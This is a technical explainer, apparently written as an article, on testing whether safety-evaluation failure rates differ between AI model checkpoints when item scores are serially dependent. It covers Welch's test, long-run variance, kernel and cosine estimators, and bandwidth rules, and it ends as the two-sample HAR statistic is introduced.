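# Welch-type t-tests with long-run variance for comparing the safety scores of successive model checkpoints

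## Comparing two checkpoints when results are not independent

A two-sample test is used to judge whether two sets of measurements come from sources with different averages. The best known is Student's t-test, and the usual refinement is Welch's t-test of 1947, which allows the two sources to differ in variance. Both are valid only when the measurements are independent of one another. Econometricians work with series such as monthly unemployment, in which nearby values are related, so they developed a Welch-type heteroskedasticity- and autocorrelation-robust (HAR) test. HAR methods stay valid when the variance changes over time and when nearby results are related.

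Developers of AI models make the same kind of comparison. They save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, run a safety evaluation on each, and want to know whether the average score has changed from one checkpoint to the next.

Take two successive checkpoints, A and B, and an evaluation that puts 400 items to each. An item is one scored unit, such as a prompt and its graded answer. The score is 1 for a failure (the model helped with a harmful request, say) and 0 for a pass. One complete pass of a checkpoint through the evaluation is a run, and the sequence in which the items execute is the run order. Checkpoint A fails 40 items, or 10%, and checkpoint B fails 60, or 15%. Either the model has become less safe, or two runs of one unchanged model could easily differ by this much. Suppose for now that each checkpoint gets its own random sample of items, so that the two runs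 have nothing in common. (When both answer the same items, it is usually better to analyse the item-by-item differences.)

### Student's test and Welch's test

A t-test divides the observed difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation the difference would show over many repetitions of the experiment. Write $\bar y_A$ for the average score of checkpoint A, $n_A$ for its number of items, and $s_A^2$ for its sample variance:

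$$s_A^2 = \frac{1}{n_A-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n_A}(y_{A,t}-\bar y_A)^2$$

Student's version pools the two sample variances into one, $s_p^2$, weighting each by its number of items minus one. The statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar y_B-\bar y_A}{s_p\sqrt{1/n_A+1/n_B}}$$

and the analyst compares it with a t-distribution on $n_A+n_B-2$ degrees of freedom. Pooling makes sense only if the two variances are equal. Welch's version keeps them apart:

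$$t = \frac{\bar y_B-\bar y_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B}}$$

The degrees of freedom then need an approximation, the Welch–Satterthwaite equation:

$$\nu = \frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1}+\dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

Degrees of freedom measure how precisely the data estimate the variance in the denominator. For normally distributed data, a sample variance from $n$ results follows a scaled chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom and has variance $2\sigma^4/(n-1)$. A weighted sum of two such quantities has no equally simple distribution, so Satterthwaite's approximation replaces it with a single scaled chi-square that has the same mean and variance. Solving for the degrees of freedom of that chi-square gives $\nu$, which always lies between the smaller of $n_A-1$ and $n_B-1$ and the total $n_A+n_B-2$.

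In the running example, the standard error is 0.0233, so $t = 0.05/0.0233 = 2.14$, with $\nu$ about 775. The p-value is about 0.03, meaning that two equally safe checkpoints would show a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. At the usual 5% level, the developer concludes that the failure rate has risen.

Welch's refinement matters less when scores are 0 or 1. The variance of such a score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate, so checkpoints with equal failure rates also have equal variances. The refinement matters more for graded scores. It also matters more when results are serially dependent, because two runs with the same failure rate can still differ in how strongly neighbouring results are correlated.

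A test's false-alarm rate, or size, is how often it comes out significant when the true averages are equal. A test at the 5% level should have a false-alarm rate of 5%. Power is how often the test comes out significant when the true averages differ by a given amount. For example, if the true failure rates were 10% and 15%, a comparison with 400 independent items per checkpoint would detect the difference about 57% of the time.

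Scores of 0 and 1 are not normally distributed, but this is a minor problem with hundreds of items. *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (Hounyo and Kim, 2026) points out that the effect of non-normality becomes negligible in large samples, while the independence assumption remains crucial.

### The variance of a mean under serial dependence

Serial dependence is a relation between results that are near each other in an ordered series. Suppose that the mean $\mu$ and the variance stay constant over the run, and that the relation between two results depends only on how many steps separate them. That number of steps is the lag, $h$. The autocovariance at lag $h$ is

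$$\gamma_h = E\left[(y_t-\mu)(y_{t+h}-\mu)\right]$$

so that $\gamma_0$ is the ordinary variance. Dividing by it gives the autocorrelation, $\rho_h=\gamma_h/\gamma_0$. A positive autocorrelation at lag 1 means that a failure makes another failure on the next item more likely.

The variance of the average of $n$ results is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, divided by $n^2$. Each result pairs with itself once, which contributes $n\gamma_0$. At each lag $h$ there are $n-h$ pairs, and each counts twice. Hence

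$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\gamma_0+2\sum_{h=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{h}{n}\right)\gamma_h\right]$$

Under independence every $\gamma_h$ beyond lag 0 is zero, and the familiar $\gamma_0/n$ remains. Otherwise, provided the autocovariances die out fast enough, the bracket approaches a fixed number as $n$ grows:

$$\Omega = \gamma_0+2\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\gamma_h$$

This is the long-run variance. Dividing it by the number of results gives the variance of the mean in large samples, which a t-test on dependent data should use in its denominator. The design factor is the variance of the mean under the actual dependence divided by its variance under independence. For a long series, it equals $\Omega/\gamma_0$.

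The simplest model of serial dependence is the first-order autoregression, in which each result carries over a fraction $r$ of the last one's deviation from the mean and adds fresh noise $e_t$:

$$y_t-\mu = r\,(y_{t-1}-\mu)+e_t$$

Multiply both sides by the deviation $h$ steps earlier and take averages. The noise term drops out, leaving $\gamma_h=r\gamma_{h-1}$ and therefore $\gamma_h=r^h\gamma_0$. The autocovariances form a geometric series, with the sum

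$$\Omega = \gamma_0\left(1+\frac{2r}{1-r}\right)=\gamma_0\,\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

At $r=0.5$ the variance of the mean is three times what the independent formula gives, and at $r=0.8$ it is nine times.

A score that can only be 0 or 1 cannot follow this equation with normally distributed noise. But the same factor holds exactly if the chance of a failure depends only on whether the previous item failed, because the autocorrelations are then also $r^h$. With a failure rate of 10% and $r=0.5$, an item fails 55% of the time after a failure and 5% of the time after a pass, so failures come in visible bursts.

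### False alarms from ignoring the dependence

Welch's statistic uses $\gamma_0$ where $\Omega$ belongs, so its denominator is too small by the square root of the design factor, $D$. When the two checkpoints are in truth equal and both runs have the same design factor, the statistic varies like a normal variable with variance $D$ instead of 1. The chance that it passes the 5% threshold of 1.96 in either direction is

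$$2\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{D}}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $r=0.5$ the effective threshold falls to 1.13 and the false-alarm rate is 26%. At $r=0.8$ the threshold is 0.65 and the rate is 51%, about the same as tossing a coin. Hounyo and Kim's simulations provide a check on this arithmetic. They generated pairs of autoregressive series with equal means, using normal noise, and counted how often Welch's test rejected equality. The last column below holds their results for 200 observations per series.

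| Lag-1 correlation $r$ | Design factor | Independent items that 400 are worth | False alarms, calculated | False alarms, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 5% | 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 327 | 7.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 267 | 11% | – |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 215 | 15% | – |
| 0.5 | 3 | 133 | 26% | 25.6% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 44 | 51% | 52.4% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 10 | 75% | 76.9% |

More data does not fix the false alarm rate, because the true variance of the mean and the variance that Welch's test uses both shrink in proportion to $1/n$, which leaves their ratio unchanged. In Hounyo and Kim's simulations, the false alarm rate at $r=0.5$ was 26.8% with 50 observations per series and 26.3% with 400.

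With $r=0.2$ in both runs, the standard error of the difference between checkpoints A and B rises to 0.029, the statistic drops to 1.75, and the p-value is about 0.08. With $r=0.5$, the statistic is 1.24 and there is no longer evidence of a change. Using the correct standard error also reduces power. At $r=0.5$, the chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 15% falls from 57% to about 24%. If only one of the two runs is autocorrelated, at $r=0.5$, the uncorrected false-alarm rate is still around 17%. Negative autocorrelation lowers the false-alarm rate, to below 1% at $r=-0.3$, but the test then misses changes that it could have caught.

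The lag-1 correlation determines the design factor only if the autoregressive model is right. Results may instead come in clusters, which are groups that share a source of variation, such as questions about one document. Suppose that each cluster has 20 consecutive items, and that any two items in the same cluster have a correlation of 0.1. The lag-1 correlation is then only 0.095, and the autoregressive formula gives a design factor of 1.21. The actual factor is 2.9, because the weak correlation persists over many lags and the long-run variance includes all of them.

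### How evaluators compute error bars

Much current practice for language models goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic. Miller treats the questions of an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error of an average score is then $\sqrt{s^2/n}$, which for scores of 0 and 1 is close to $\sqrt{\bar y(1-\bar y)/n}$. To compare two models on separate samples, Miller divides the difference between their average scores by the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and checks the result against the normal distribution. For checkpoints A and B this amounts to Welch's test, since with 775 degrees of freedom the t-distribution and the normal are practically the same.

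Miller does deal with one kind of dependence, which arises when questions come in clusters. The clustered standard error adds the cross-products of all pairs of scores within a cluster to the ordinary variance. On evaluations of Anthropic's own models, this made the standard error 3.05 times as large for DROP, a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H. Squaring the DROP ratio gives a design factor of about 9, as severe as an autoregression with $r=0.8$.

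The clustered formula adds to the ordinary variance the covariances between results with the same label, while the long-run variance adds those between results close together in the series. Clustered standard errors therefore require the analyst to identify the clusters, and results in different clusters must be independent. If a fault in the grading system distorts the scores of forty consecutive answers drawn from thirty different passages, clustering by passage will miss most of the resulting correlation.

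Sample-size planning makes the same assumption of independence. In a worked example, Miller calculates that 969 independent questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. With a design factor of 3, about 2,900 questions would be needed.

*L2-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of language teaching with 1,000 tasks and three runs of each, follows Miller in treating its tasks as a sample and combines the variance between tasks with the variance between runs of the same task. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's February 2026 summary of its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The usual error bar, the standard deviation over $\sqrt n$, is valid for generalized accuracy but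 too wide for benchmark accuracy. A developer who cares only about how checkpoints perform on these 400 items therefore has less uncertainty to account for than one who wants to know how they handle harmful requests in general.

Software now automates most of the calculations. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that turns a table of item scores into confidence intervals, significance tests, clustered intervals and power estimates. In a demonstration using the published accuracy of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons. The item-level scores were not public, so Chandrahas reconstructed them as independent draws, which removed any dependence between questions. Positive dependence would make more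 of the gaps doubtful. None of the library's methods uses the order of the items. Its permutation test for separate samples does not solve this problem, because shuffling the scores destroys the dependence that widens the true spread.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a similar tool, evalstats, for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. It picks its methods by data type, sample size, design and the number of conditions compared, but not by run order. Arawjo has also not yet validated its intervals for differences between separate samples, such as those from checkpoints A and B. Either tool would still improve on common practice, since Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

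Error bars, when reported, are often too narrow. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that naive standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than corrected ones in a safety application and a political-ideology application. Some published intervals are even narrower because they reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same problems. One example is the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents in command-line environments. Its intervals separate four of 16 neighbouring pairs of models, but all 16 pairs overlap when Messing's intervals are used.

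Serial dependence does not cause these shortfalls, since Messing's model does not depend on the order of the items. Messing's safety analysis used 141 responses from four models to prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, with three AI models judging whether each response was safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, disagreements between judges over particular items for another 16.7%, and interactions between judge and prompt wording for 12.4%. The missing variance also differs from serial dependence as the sample grows, because adding items does not average out the effect of the choice of judge. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, the naive 95% interval had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000.

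The 53 to 70% does not carry straight over to a comparison of checkpoints. Messing's corrected interval allows for a change to new judges, and Messing notes that it is too wide when the panel is fixed, covering the truth 99 to 100% of the time. Scoring both checkpoints with the same judge and the same prompts removes much of this variance when the scores are subtracted. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, relies on this to measure how fine-tuning shifts a model's safety behaviour. A judge's biases cancel as long as they are the same before and after the change, but not if the judge itself changes between runs or reacts to something else that differs between the checkpoints, such as a longer style of answer. A long-run variance does not account for these remaining biases, because analysts estimate it from deviations around each run's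 own average, and an offset that applies to a whole run moves the average without changing the deviations.

Kaplan also comes close to directly checking the false-alarm rate by comparing two independent samples from one unchanged model, where the true difference is zero. The unit of analysis in this comparison is the question, with its six paraphrases kept together as a cluster. The analysis does not use the order of execution.

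As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply the Welch-type HAR test to the safety scores of model checkpoints. Hounyo and Kim apply their test to an experiment on working from home and to US unemployment and inflation. The closest work in machine learning is *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026), which compares classifiers on overlapping windows of time-series data. It computes the difference in accuracy for each window, subtracts the average for each recording session, and estimates a long-run variance from the remainder, with weights that decline as the lag grows. For a fixed set of recordings, it uses the normal threshold of 1.96 without a degrees-of-freedom adjustment, as if the long-run variance were known exactly.

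## Estimating the long-run variance of a run

An evaluator has to estimate the long-run variance from the same few hundred scores whose average is in question. Its definition suggests an obvious way: replace every autocovariance with its sample version,

$$\hat\gamma_h=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n-h}(y_t-\bar y)(y_{t+h}-\bar y)$$

and add them all up. The answer is zero for every possible run. Together the sample autocovariances contain every product of two deviations from the average, so they add up to the square of the summed deviations:

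$$\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{h=1}^{n-1}\hat\gamma_h=\frac1n\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar y)\right]^2=0$$

Deviations from an average always sum to zero.

The exact variance formula for a finite run multiplies each autocovariance by $1-h/n$. With those weights the sum is no longer zero, but it is still a very noisy estimate. For 400 items it combines autocovariances at 399 lags, the last of which comes from a single pair of results, and each item added to the run adds another lag. The climate-science paper *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean* (Zwiers and von Storch, 1993) reports that plugging in every sample autocorrelation gives highly variable estimates and very poor tests. Methods that estimate only a few numbers do better.

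### Effective sample size from the lag-1 correlation

Climatologists compare average temperatures from daily records, in which one warm day tends to follow another. Their usual correction assumes a first-order autoregression, so that the lag-1 correlation alone determines the design factor. The analyst estimates this correlation as $\hat r=\hat\gamma_1/\hat\gamma_0$ and computes an effective sample size:

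$$\hat n_e = n\,\frac{1-\hat r}{1+\hat r}$$

The effective sample size $\hat n_e$ is the number of items divided by the estimated design factor. The standard error becomes $s/\sqrt{\hat n_e}$, and the threshold comes from a t-distribution with $\hat n_e-1$ degrees of freedom.

Zwiers and von Storch tried the method on simulated autoregressive series with normal noise and a true mean of zero. They used six lengths from 15 to 240 and lag-1 correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and drew 1,000 series for each of the 18 combinations. Then they counted how often a test at the 5% level rejected the true mean, both with the effective size computed from the true correlation and with the estimated one. Some of their results:

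| Length | Lag-1 correlation | True effective size | False alarms, size known | False alarms, size estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 2.2% | 16.9% |
| 30 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 3.8% | 11.6% |
| 60 | 0.6 | 15.5 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| 120 | 0.6 | 30.5 | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| 60 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 1.4% | 17.0% |
| 240 | 0.9 | 13.2 | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| 240 | 0.3 | 129.6 | 4.8% | 5.2% |

The test is too cautious when the effective size is known and small, partly because a dependent series holds more information about its variance than about its mean. For estimating the variance of a normal autoregression, the effective size is about $n(1-r^2)/(1+r^2)$, which at $r=0.9$ is twice $n_e$. A t-distribution with $n_e-1$ degrees of freedom therefore overstates the uncertainty in $s^2$ and sets the threshold too high.

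When the analyst has to estimate the effective size, the error is in the opposite direction. In short series, the estimated correlation tends to be too low, which makes the estimated effective size too large. With 15 results and a true correlation of 0.9, the true effective size was 1.6 and the average estimate was 5.1. Zwiers and von Storch advise users to expect a false-alarm rate of about 10% when the true effective size is near 15, and close to the intended 5% when it is above 30. For two samples, they apply the limit of 30 to the sum of the two effective sizes. Their two-sample version also pools the variances and the correlations, which assumes that both samples have the same variance and the same correlation.

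They also offer a test that uses the ordinary t-statistic without computing an effective size. Its threshold comes from a simulated table, indexed by the length of the series and $\hat r$. For 240 results and $\hat r=0.5$, the 5% threshold is 3.54. For 240 results at a correlation of 0.9, the test reduced the false-alarm rate from 9.0% to 5.4%. The table doesn't cover series longer than 240 results.

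A run of 400 items has an effective size above 30 for any lag-1 correlation up to 0.86, so small-sample error is rarely the main worry. The autoregressive assumption matters more. For the clusters of 20 items in the previous section, it gives a design factor of 1.21 instead of 2.9, so the correction would lower the false-alarm rate only from 25% to about 21%. Zwiers and von Storch also warn against using their tests on data that are far from normal, such as daily rainfall. Scores from a run with very few failures have a similar distribution, with many zeros and an occasional large value.

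### Kernel estimators

A kernel estimator needs no model of the dependence. It is a weighted sum of the sample autocovariances, with weights that decline as the lag grows. Econometricians mostly use the weights that Whitney Newey and Kenneth West proposed in 1987, which fall in a straight line and reach zero at a lag $S$ called the bandwidth:

$$\hat\Omega_S=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{h=1}^{S-1}\left(1-\frac hS\right)\hat\gamma_h$$

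For example, with $S=4$, the weights at lags 1, 2 and 3 are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. This gradual decline ensures that the estimate is never negative, whereas a sudden cut-off could make it negative.

The analyst has to choose the bandwidth $S$. A small bandwidth leaves out covariances at long lags and shrinks those at short ones, so under positive dependence the estimate is too low on average. A traditional textbook rule, $0.75\,n^{1/3}$ rounded up, gives $S=6$ for 400 items. In an autoregression with $r=0.5$, the true design factor is 3, but the weighted sum is only 2.34 at $S=6$, compared with 2.85 at $S=26$. By itself, the shortfall at $S=6$ would raise the false-alarm rate to about 8%.

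For the clusters of 20, where the true factor is 2.9, the figures are 1.44 at $S=6$ and 2.39 at $S=26$. The wider bandwidth recovers most of the dependence that the lag-1 correlation misses, but only because it is longer than the clusters.

Widening the bandwidth $S$ makes the variance estimate noisier, and the usual normal thresholds do not account for this noise. They are based on a limit in which $S$ grows more slowly than $n$ and the estimate converges to the true value. *Prediction-powered inference for time series across space* (2026) includes a method that combines a kernel variance estimate with normal thresholds. According to *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025), tests on time series usually raise too many false alarms, and this problem grows with the strength of the dependence and disappears only in large samples.

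### Thresholds for a fixed bandwidth

In an actual run $S/n$ is a definite number, such as 0.065 for $S=26$ and $n=400$. In the early 2000s Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang studied the case where the ratio $b=S/n$ stays fixed as the run grows. The estimate then approaches $\Omega$ multiplied by a random quantity, whose distribution depends on the weights and on $b$ but not on the autocorrelations of the data. The numerator and denominator of the t-statistic are both proportional to $\sqrt\Omega$, so $\Omega$ cancels and leaves a known distribution. Its tails are heavier than those of the normal distribution, and statisticians find its thresholds by simulation.

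The size of the adjustment can be roughly estimated from John Tukey's 1949 suggestion that such a variance estimate behaves approximately like one with a certain number of degrees of freedom, which is $1.5/b$ for the Newey–West weights. At $b=0.065$ this gives 23 degrees of freedom, and the 5% threshold of a t-distribution rises from 1.96 to 2.07. Subtracting the run's own average also lowers the estimate by a fraction of about $b$, which raises the threshold to roughly 2.14. Fixed-bandwidth thresholds account for both effects, but they do not correct the bias from shrinking and dropping autocovariances, so a bandwidth that is too short still produces false alarms.

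At the extreme of $b=1$, the weights become $1-h/n$ and the estimator is the noisy sum over all lags. Kiefer, Vogelsang and Helle Bunzel made this into a valid test in 2000 by giving it suitable thresholds, but the test loses power. In simulations of 200 results with $r=0.7$, Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018) found in *HAR Inference* that its power was up to 23 percentage points lower than that of a test using the true long-run variance.

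### Series estimators

The thresholds of kernel tests usually require special tables. A series estimator avoids this by measuring the slow fluctuations in a run one at a time. The analyst subtracts the run's average from every score, multiplies the result by each of $K$ smooth waves, and adds up the products:

$$z_k=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^n\phi_k(t)\,(y_t-\bar y),\qquad \phi_k(t)=\sqrt2\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k\,(t-\tfrac12)}{n}\right)$$

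The estimate of the long-run variance is the average of the squared coefficients:

$$\hat\Omega=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K z_k^2$$

The first wave declines from the start of the run to the end, so $z_1$ is large when failures concentrate in one half. The second completes one full cycle and contrasts the middle of the run with its two ends. These imbalances stay small if failures are independent, but a few bursts of failures can make one part of the run much worse than another, and the same bursts make the average unreliable.

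The variance of a coefficient makes this exact:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_k)\approx\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^n\phi_k(s)\,\phi_k(t)\,\gamma_{|t-s|}$$

A slow wave hardly changes over the few lags at which the autocovariance $\gamma_{|t-s|}$ is not close to zero, so $\phi_k(s)$ is nearly equal to $\phi_k(t)$ at those lags. The double sum is then approximately the average of $\phi_k(t)^2$, which is 1, times the sum of the autocovariances at all lags, positive and negative, which is $\Omega$. Every slow coefficient therefore has a variance of about $\Omega$.

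By the same argument, the coefficients of two different waves have a covariance of $\Omega$ times the average of $\phi_j(t)\phi_k(t)$, which is zero because the waves are orthogonal. Each wave also sums to zero over the run, so its coefficient is uncorrelated with $\bar y$. Under a central limit theorem for dependent data, $\bar y$ and the coefficients are jointly normal in large samples, and uncorrelated jointly normal quantities are independent. The $K$ coefficients therefore behave like $K$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\Omega$.

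Hounyo and Kim prove the corresponding limit for a fixed $K$: each squared coefficient approaches $\Omega$ times a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. The t-statistic for a single average is

$$t=\frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar y-\mu)}{\sqrt{\hat\Omega}}=\frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar y-\mu)/\sqrt\Omega}{\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K z_k^2/\Omega}}$$

The numerator on the right is a standard normal variable. The denominator is the square root of an independent chi-square variable divided by its $K$ degrees of freedom. By definition, this ratio has a t-distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom, so the threshold comes from an ordinary t-table.

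For this reason, *Autocorrelation Robust Inference Using Series Variance Estimator and Testing-optimal Smoothing Parameter* (Sun, 2011) requires the waves to be orthonormal and to average zero. The zero average also means that adding a constant to every score leaves the coefficients unchanged, so estimating the mean does not bias the variance estimate downwards as it does with kernel weights. Averages over consecutive blocks of results can serve a similar purpose to cosines.

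The ordinary sample variance is the special case $K = n-1$. The squared coefficients of all $n-1$ cosines add up to the sum of squared deviations, so $\hat\Omega$ equals $s^2$ and has $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Student's method therefore treats fast and slow fluctuations alike, which is right only when they are equally large. A series test with a small $K$ uses only the slow ones.

### The trade-off in choosing K

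More waves make the estimate steadier. The standard deviation of $\hat\Omega$, relative to the true value, is about $\sqrt{2/K}$, and the t-threshold falls towards the normal 1.96 as $K$ grows. But higher waves vary faster, and under positive dependence fast fluctuations are smaller than slow ones. For an autoregression, the variance of the coefficient at wave $k$ is approximately

$$\Omega\,\frac{(1-r)^2}{1-2r\cos(\pi k/n)+r^2}$$

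which declines as $k$ grows. Averaging this over the first $K$ waves gives the bias for a run of 400 items:

| K | 5% threshold | Random error of the estimate | Bias at $r=0.5$ | Bias at $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.57 | 63% | −0.1% | −1% |
| 10 | 2.23 | 45% | −0.5% | −4% |
| 21 | 2.08 | 31% | −2% | −15% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 20% | −9% | −41% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 14% | −24% | −63% |
| 399 | 1.97 | 7% | −67% | −89% |

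The threshold in the second column allows for the random error but not for the bias. At $K=21$ and $r=0.8$, the 15% bias raises the false-alarm rate to about 7%. Reducing the number of waves to five would nearly remove the bias, but the test would miss more real changes because the threshold would be higher.

The effect of $K$ also depends on which waves are used. The $K$ cosines above complete up to $K/2$ full cycles per run, while the alternating cosines and sines that Hounyo and Kim define complete up to $K$. With 21 of their waves, the bias at $r=0.8$ would be about 35% instead of 15%. An analyst who uses a paper's rule for $K$ should therefore also use that paper's waves.

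### Rules for the bandwidth and the number of cosines

Lazarus and colleagues derived their rules by putting a price on both errors. Their penalty gives a weight of 0.9 to the squared excess of the false-alarm rate over 5%, and 0.1 to the squared loss of power. They minimised it for the average of a normal autoregression with $r=0.7$, which gives

$$S=1.3\,n^{1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad K=0.4\,n^{2/3}$$

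for the Newey–West and the cosine estimator respectively. With 400 items, the bandwidth is 26. The number of cosines comes to 21.7, which their convention rounds down to 21.

Suppose that checkpoint A's failure rate is 10% and that its results follow an autoregressive pattern with $r=0.5$. The long-run variance is then 0.27, and the standard error of the failure rate is 2.6 percentage points. With 21 cosines the threshold is 2.08, so the 95% interval typically extends about 5.4 points either side of the estimate. Treating the items as independent would give 2.9 points. About 0.3 points of the difference come from estimating the long-run variance, and the rest comes from the dependence between items.

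Lazarus and colleagues tested the rules by simulating regressions with 200 observations and counting false alarms at the 5% level. The column headings give the lag-1 correlation of the series whose long-run variance the test uses.

| Method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newey–West, textbook bandwidth, normal threshold | 8.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Newey–West, $S=1.3\,n^{1/2}$, fixed-bandwidth threshold | 6.7% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
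| Cosines, $K=0.4\,n^{2/3}$, t-threshold | 6.2% | 7.1% | 9.7% |

These tests are of a regression slope, which is harder to test than an average. For an average at a correlation of 0.7, the theoretical approximation gives a false-alarm rate of 6.7% with the Newey–West rule and 6.4% with the cosine rule. In simulations of the same case, the textbook method's rate was nearly 14%.

A second set of simulations imitated 207 US macroeconomic series, with random shocks drawn from the real data. For 95% of the series, the false-alarm rate in tests of an average was at most 6% with the cosine method, 7% with the new Newey–West rule and 15% with the textbook method. Also for 95% of the series, the loss of power compared with knowing the true long-run variance was at most about 8 percentage points with the cosine method and 3 with the textbook method. The cosine method's greater loss of power seems worth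 accepting in a safety comparison, where the textbook method would often give a false alarm.

The results also held under several kinds of non-normal noise, including heavily skewed noise. None of the designs used scores of 0 and 1, so the evidence for pass-or-fail evaluations is indirect. The two new rules performed similarly when testing a single quantity, and Lazarus and colleagues call the choice between them a matter of convenience. For checkpoint scores, the cosines are more convenient because the analyst can use a standard t-table.

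### Tying the threshold to the assumed persistence

The Lazarus rules depend only on the number of results. They suit moderate persistence, meaning positive dependence that fades at least as fast as in an autoregression with $r=0.7$. In Dou's (2024) *Optimal HAR inference*, the analyst instead states the strongest persistence that the test should withstand, and that limit determines both the number of cosines and the threshold.

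The usual advice for a persistent series is to use so few cosines that the bias is negligible. Dou uses more cosines, accepts some bias, and multiplies the t-threshold by a factor that covers the largest bias possible under a stated maximum correlation. With 100 results and a maximum correlation of 0.8, a test with an ordinary t-threshold must use only three cosines to keep its false-alarm rate below 6%, which gives a threshold of 3.18. Dou's test uses six cosines and a factor of 1.13, for a threshold of 2.77. After the two tests' false-alarm rates are equalised, the three-cosine test still needs a squared effect 28.9% larger than Dou's test does to detect a change half of the time.

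Dou compares this test with the best possible test under the same limit. Averaged over effects of different sizes, the cosine test's power was 0.438, and the theoretical maximum was 0.442. A more elaborate variance estimator could therefore add very little power under Dou's assumptions, which include normally distributed data.

What matters in Dou's calculations is mainly the product $n(1-r)$, where $r$ is the maximum correlation. For products up to 40, the best number of cosines hardly changes with the length of the series. Dou's values for 100 results therefore translate approximately to 400 items:

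| Maximum lag-1 correlation, 400 items | Cosines | Factor | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.05 | 2.38 |
| 0.925 | 7 | 1.07 | 2.53 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 1.13 | 2.77 |
| 0.975 | 4 | 1.26 | 3.50 |
| 0.9875 | 3 | 1.55 | 4.93 |

The two approaches give similar numbers of cosines when dependence is weaker. For 100 results, the Lazarus rule gives eight, while Dou's choice is seven at a maximum correlation of 0.7 and nine at 0.6.

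The two methods can give very different margins when persistence is strong. Dou computed 95% intervals for the average US unemployment rate from monthly data for 1948 to 2019, which have a lag-1 correlation of about 0.99. The Lazarus rule gave 36 cosines and a margin of 0.54 percentage points. Dou's test used four cosines and a factor of 1.33, and gave a margin of 1.52 points. The narrower interval probably covers the true average less than 95% of the time, because the Lazarus rule was not designed for such strong persistence.

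This approach is weakest in how it sets the limit. Dou notes that nobody can estimate the limit from the data under test and still guarantee the false-alarm rate, yet the practical instructions are to fit an autoregression to those data and use the result. Short series tend to understate the correlation, as the effective-sample-size simulations showed, so the limit will often be too low. A developer with records of earlier runs can do better by setting the limit from those runs before looking at the new comparison.

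Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal (2026), in *Inference Optimal Long Run Variance Estimation with Lugsail Kernels*, try to remove the bias instead of allowing for it in the threshold. Kernel estimates are too low on average under positive dependence, and their distribution is skewed, so most individual estimates fall below even that average. The proposed remedy combines two kernel estimates with different bandwidths. With Newey–West weights it is

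$$2\,\hat\Omega_{S}-\hat\Omega_{S/2}$$

Halving the bandwidth roughly doubles the bias, so the subtraction cancels most of it. For an autoregression with $r=0.5$ and $S=26$, the true design factor is 3, the two estimates are 2.846 and 2.692, and their combination is 3.000.

The cancellation permits much shorter bandwidths. For 400 items, Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal's rule gives a bandwidth of about 6 for $r=0.5$ and 16 for $r=0.8$. In their simulations of 500 results with a correlation of 0.75, the test had a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5%. The test's thresholds require simulation, and the combined estimate can be negative, in which case the analyst has to use the ordinary kernel estimate instead. The bandwidth rule also assumes an autoregression and needs an estimate of $r$. On the clusters of 20 items, where the lag-1 correlation is only 0.095, the rule would give a bandwidth of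 about one. Every autocovariance beyond lag 0 would then have a weight of zero, so the estimate would leave out the dependence entirely.

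## The two-sample test with Welch degrees of freedom

A comparison of two checkpoints needs two long-run variances, one for each run, and the threshold has to allow for the noise in both estimates. Hounyo and Kim worked out such a test in a paper that they first posted in December 2025, then revised and retitled in July 2026. Their statistic is Welch's, with a series estimate of the long-run variance in place of each sample variance:

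$$t=\frac{\bar y_B-\bar y_A}{\sqrt{\hat\Omega_A/n_A+\hat\Omega_B/n_B}}$$

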